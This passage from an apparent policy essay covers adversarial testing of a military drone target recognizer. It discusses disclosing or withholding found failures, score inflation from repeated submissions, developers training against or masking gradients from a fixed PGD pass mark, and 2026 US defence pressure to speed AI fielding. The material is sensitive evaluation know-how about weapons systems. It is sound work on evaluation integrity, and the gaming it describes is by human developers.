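The full record would be very useful to an enemy who builds decoys, so the programme should restrict access to it. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that even requests for bids can disclose gaps in current capabilities, and it suggests putting sensitive requirements in a classified version. Commanders who use the recognizer still need to know its failure modes so they can work around them.

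### Giving failures to the developer

A developer can't easily repair a failure without knowing about it, but once the recognizer has been trained on the harvesters it wrongly accepted, its success on them is little evidence of how it will handle other vehicles. In the 2018 pose experiments, for example, retraining AlexNet on some objects helped little with others from the same classes.

Testers can handle this with the manual's two test datasets. They can move disclosed failures into the shared dataset, where the developer can use them to detect relapses, and add fresh cases to the independent one. The manual provides for the independent dataset to grow over time.

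Testers can also disclose only some of the failures. If they have found ten failure modes, they might give the developer five and withhold five. Suppose the repaired recognizer then rejects all five disclosed cases and three of the withheld ones. The repair may work beyond its own examples, but any retraining might have changed the result, because testers found these inputs by searching for errors in one particular set of weights.

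The developer can check this by retraining a second copy from a new random start, without the disclosed failures. If that copy also rejects two of the five withheld cases, the repair may account for only one of the three rejections. The check requires an extra training run, and five cases are too few for a precise answer, but without it the programme could pay for a repair that did almost nothing.

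Withholding failures from the developer is an ethical problem when one of them is an ambulance accepted as a target. Testers should disclose any failure that could kill someone if left unrepaired, even though they lose a test case. They can then look for different emergency vehicles for the next test.

Information also leaks through repeated scoring. If a developer submits 20 versions, each with a true false-acceptance rate of 3%, and their errors fall on different images, the best version will typically score about 2% by chance on a holdout sample of 1,000 images. A developer who submits only that version for approval gets a better score without improving the recognizer. The programme should therefore limit the number of official attempts and use new vehicle types for the final one.

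### The trouble with pass marks

A contract could require the recognizer to accept no more than 10% of unknown images after a 40-step PGD search with a budget of 8/255. This requirement is clear and easy to enforce, but the developer can train against that search. Such training may not help against other problems. On CIFAR-100, ATOM's training with PGD gave it little protection against ordinary image faults. A developer could also pass, perhaps unintentionally, by making the recognizer's gradients useless to PGD.

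Having no pass mark is risky too. The government might find that the recognizer accepts ambulances and have no contractual right to refuse it.

A pass mark that counts only one kind of error can make the product worse. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes a chemical agent detector whose developer is rewarded only for detecting attacks. Training then tends to produce so many false alarms that the detector may be unusable. If a contract penalizes only false acceptances, a recognizer could pass by rejecting nearly everything, including real launchers. The contract should therefore also set a minimum acceptance rate for listed targets, measured at the same threshold as false acceptances.

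A better requirement would state the required result and the search set but keep the test objects and search method secret. For example, the recognizer might have to reject every emergency vehicle from at least 98% of headings while accepting 95% of listed targets. Testers could change the vehicles and the optimizer for each round, so training against one known attack would help less.

Vendors could fairly object that they can't price a contract if passing depends on how clever an unknown test team is. The government can reduce this uncertainty by stating the maximum effort the team will spend, such as 600 hours of computing and four people for two weeks, and by providing a practice version of the search. Some uncertainty will remain and may raise bids.

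If one confirmed failure can delay the programme, the programme office benefits from hiring testers who won't find any. An independent test organization should therefore choose the search team and check its skill by seeing whether it finds planted weaknesses. It may also be wise to fail a recognizer only for the most harmful errors and to treat the rest as grounds for repair or restrictions on use.

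### Pressure for speed in 2026

In January 2026 the department issued an AI strategy that treats delay as a major danger. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy seeks to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, defence secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing and other areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

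The board can't waive the federal laws on operational and live fire testing that the manual cites. According to Lawfare, Congress has also ordered the department to create a framework, including testing procedures, for assessing its major AI systems. But the detailed requirements for withheld data and out-of-distribution samples appear in a departmental manual, so the board could presumably waive them.

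On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum to speed up the adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive move away from putting cautious governance first.

The memorandum may also help testers. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, it orders an AI test range and standardized testing methods. A shared range could make it cheaper to confirm search results. Standard methods would make vendors easier to compare, but a fixed standard attack would encourage them to train to the test, as a fixed pass mark would.

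NSPM-11 also orders an update to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires a pre-development review to verify that a weapon's design accounts for risks to non-targets and that its test plans cover realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. If the update weakens those provisions, programmes will have less reason to pay for a search for false acceptances.

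The test offices may also find it harder to resist pressure. The office that published the two guidebooks was part of the under secretary for research and engineering's organization, which now also includes the barrier removal team. The director of operational testing approves exceptions to the AI testing manual for programmes the director's office oversees. In March 2026 that post had only a stand-in, Carroll Quade, who signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) as the official performing the director's duties.

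The department is still writing test rules, however. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". A month later, he approved a new binding manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which sets procedures for testing cyber defences during development.

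There is a good case for testing and fielding updates quickly. If a range campaign takes six months and the developer updates the recognizer monthly, the results describe a version that is six updates old. Meanwhile, troops have to use an older recognizer, which may make more errors, or go without one. Quick updates can also repair a weakness before an enemy builds many decoys to exploit it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, ask whether existing acquisition routes can keep pace with systems whose data and models keep changing.

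An update released without this search can put the same error on every drone at once. If a new version starts accepting ambulances as targets, people may be killed before a repair arrives the following month. Waiving the search also leaves commanders without the information they need to restrict the recognizer's use.

The two aims conflict less than the word "blocker" suggests, because most of a search runs on computers. Under the strategy, a primary criterion for future purchases is the ability to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. A custom radar recognizer would have no public release, but the 30-day limit is still useful for judging what is possible. Testers could rerun old failures and the holdout sample on the first day, search for a week, and spend the next two weeks checking the results against archived sensor images.

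New range measurements might take longer. In the meantime, analysts could use the new version as a search aid while the weapon keeps the old one. The Barrier Removal Board could get the recognizer to the field sooner, without cutting any of its tests, by speeding up data-sharing approvals and contracts for range time.
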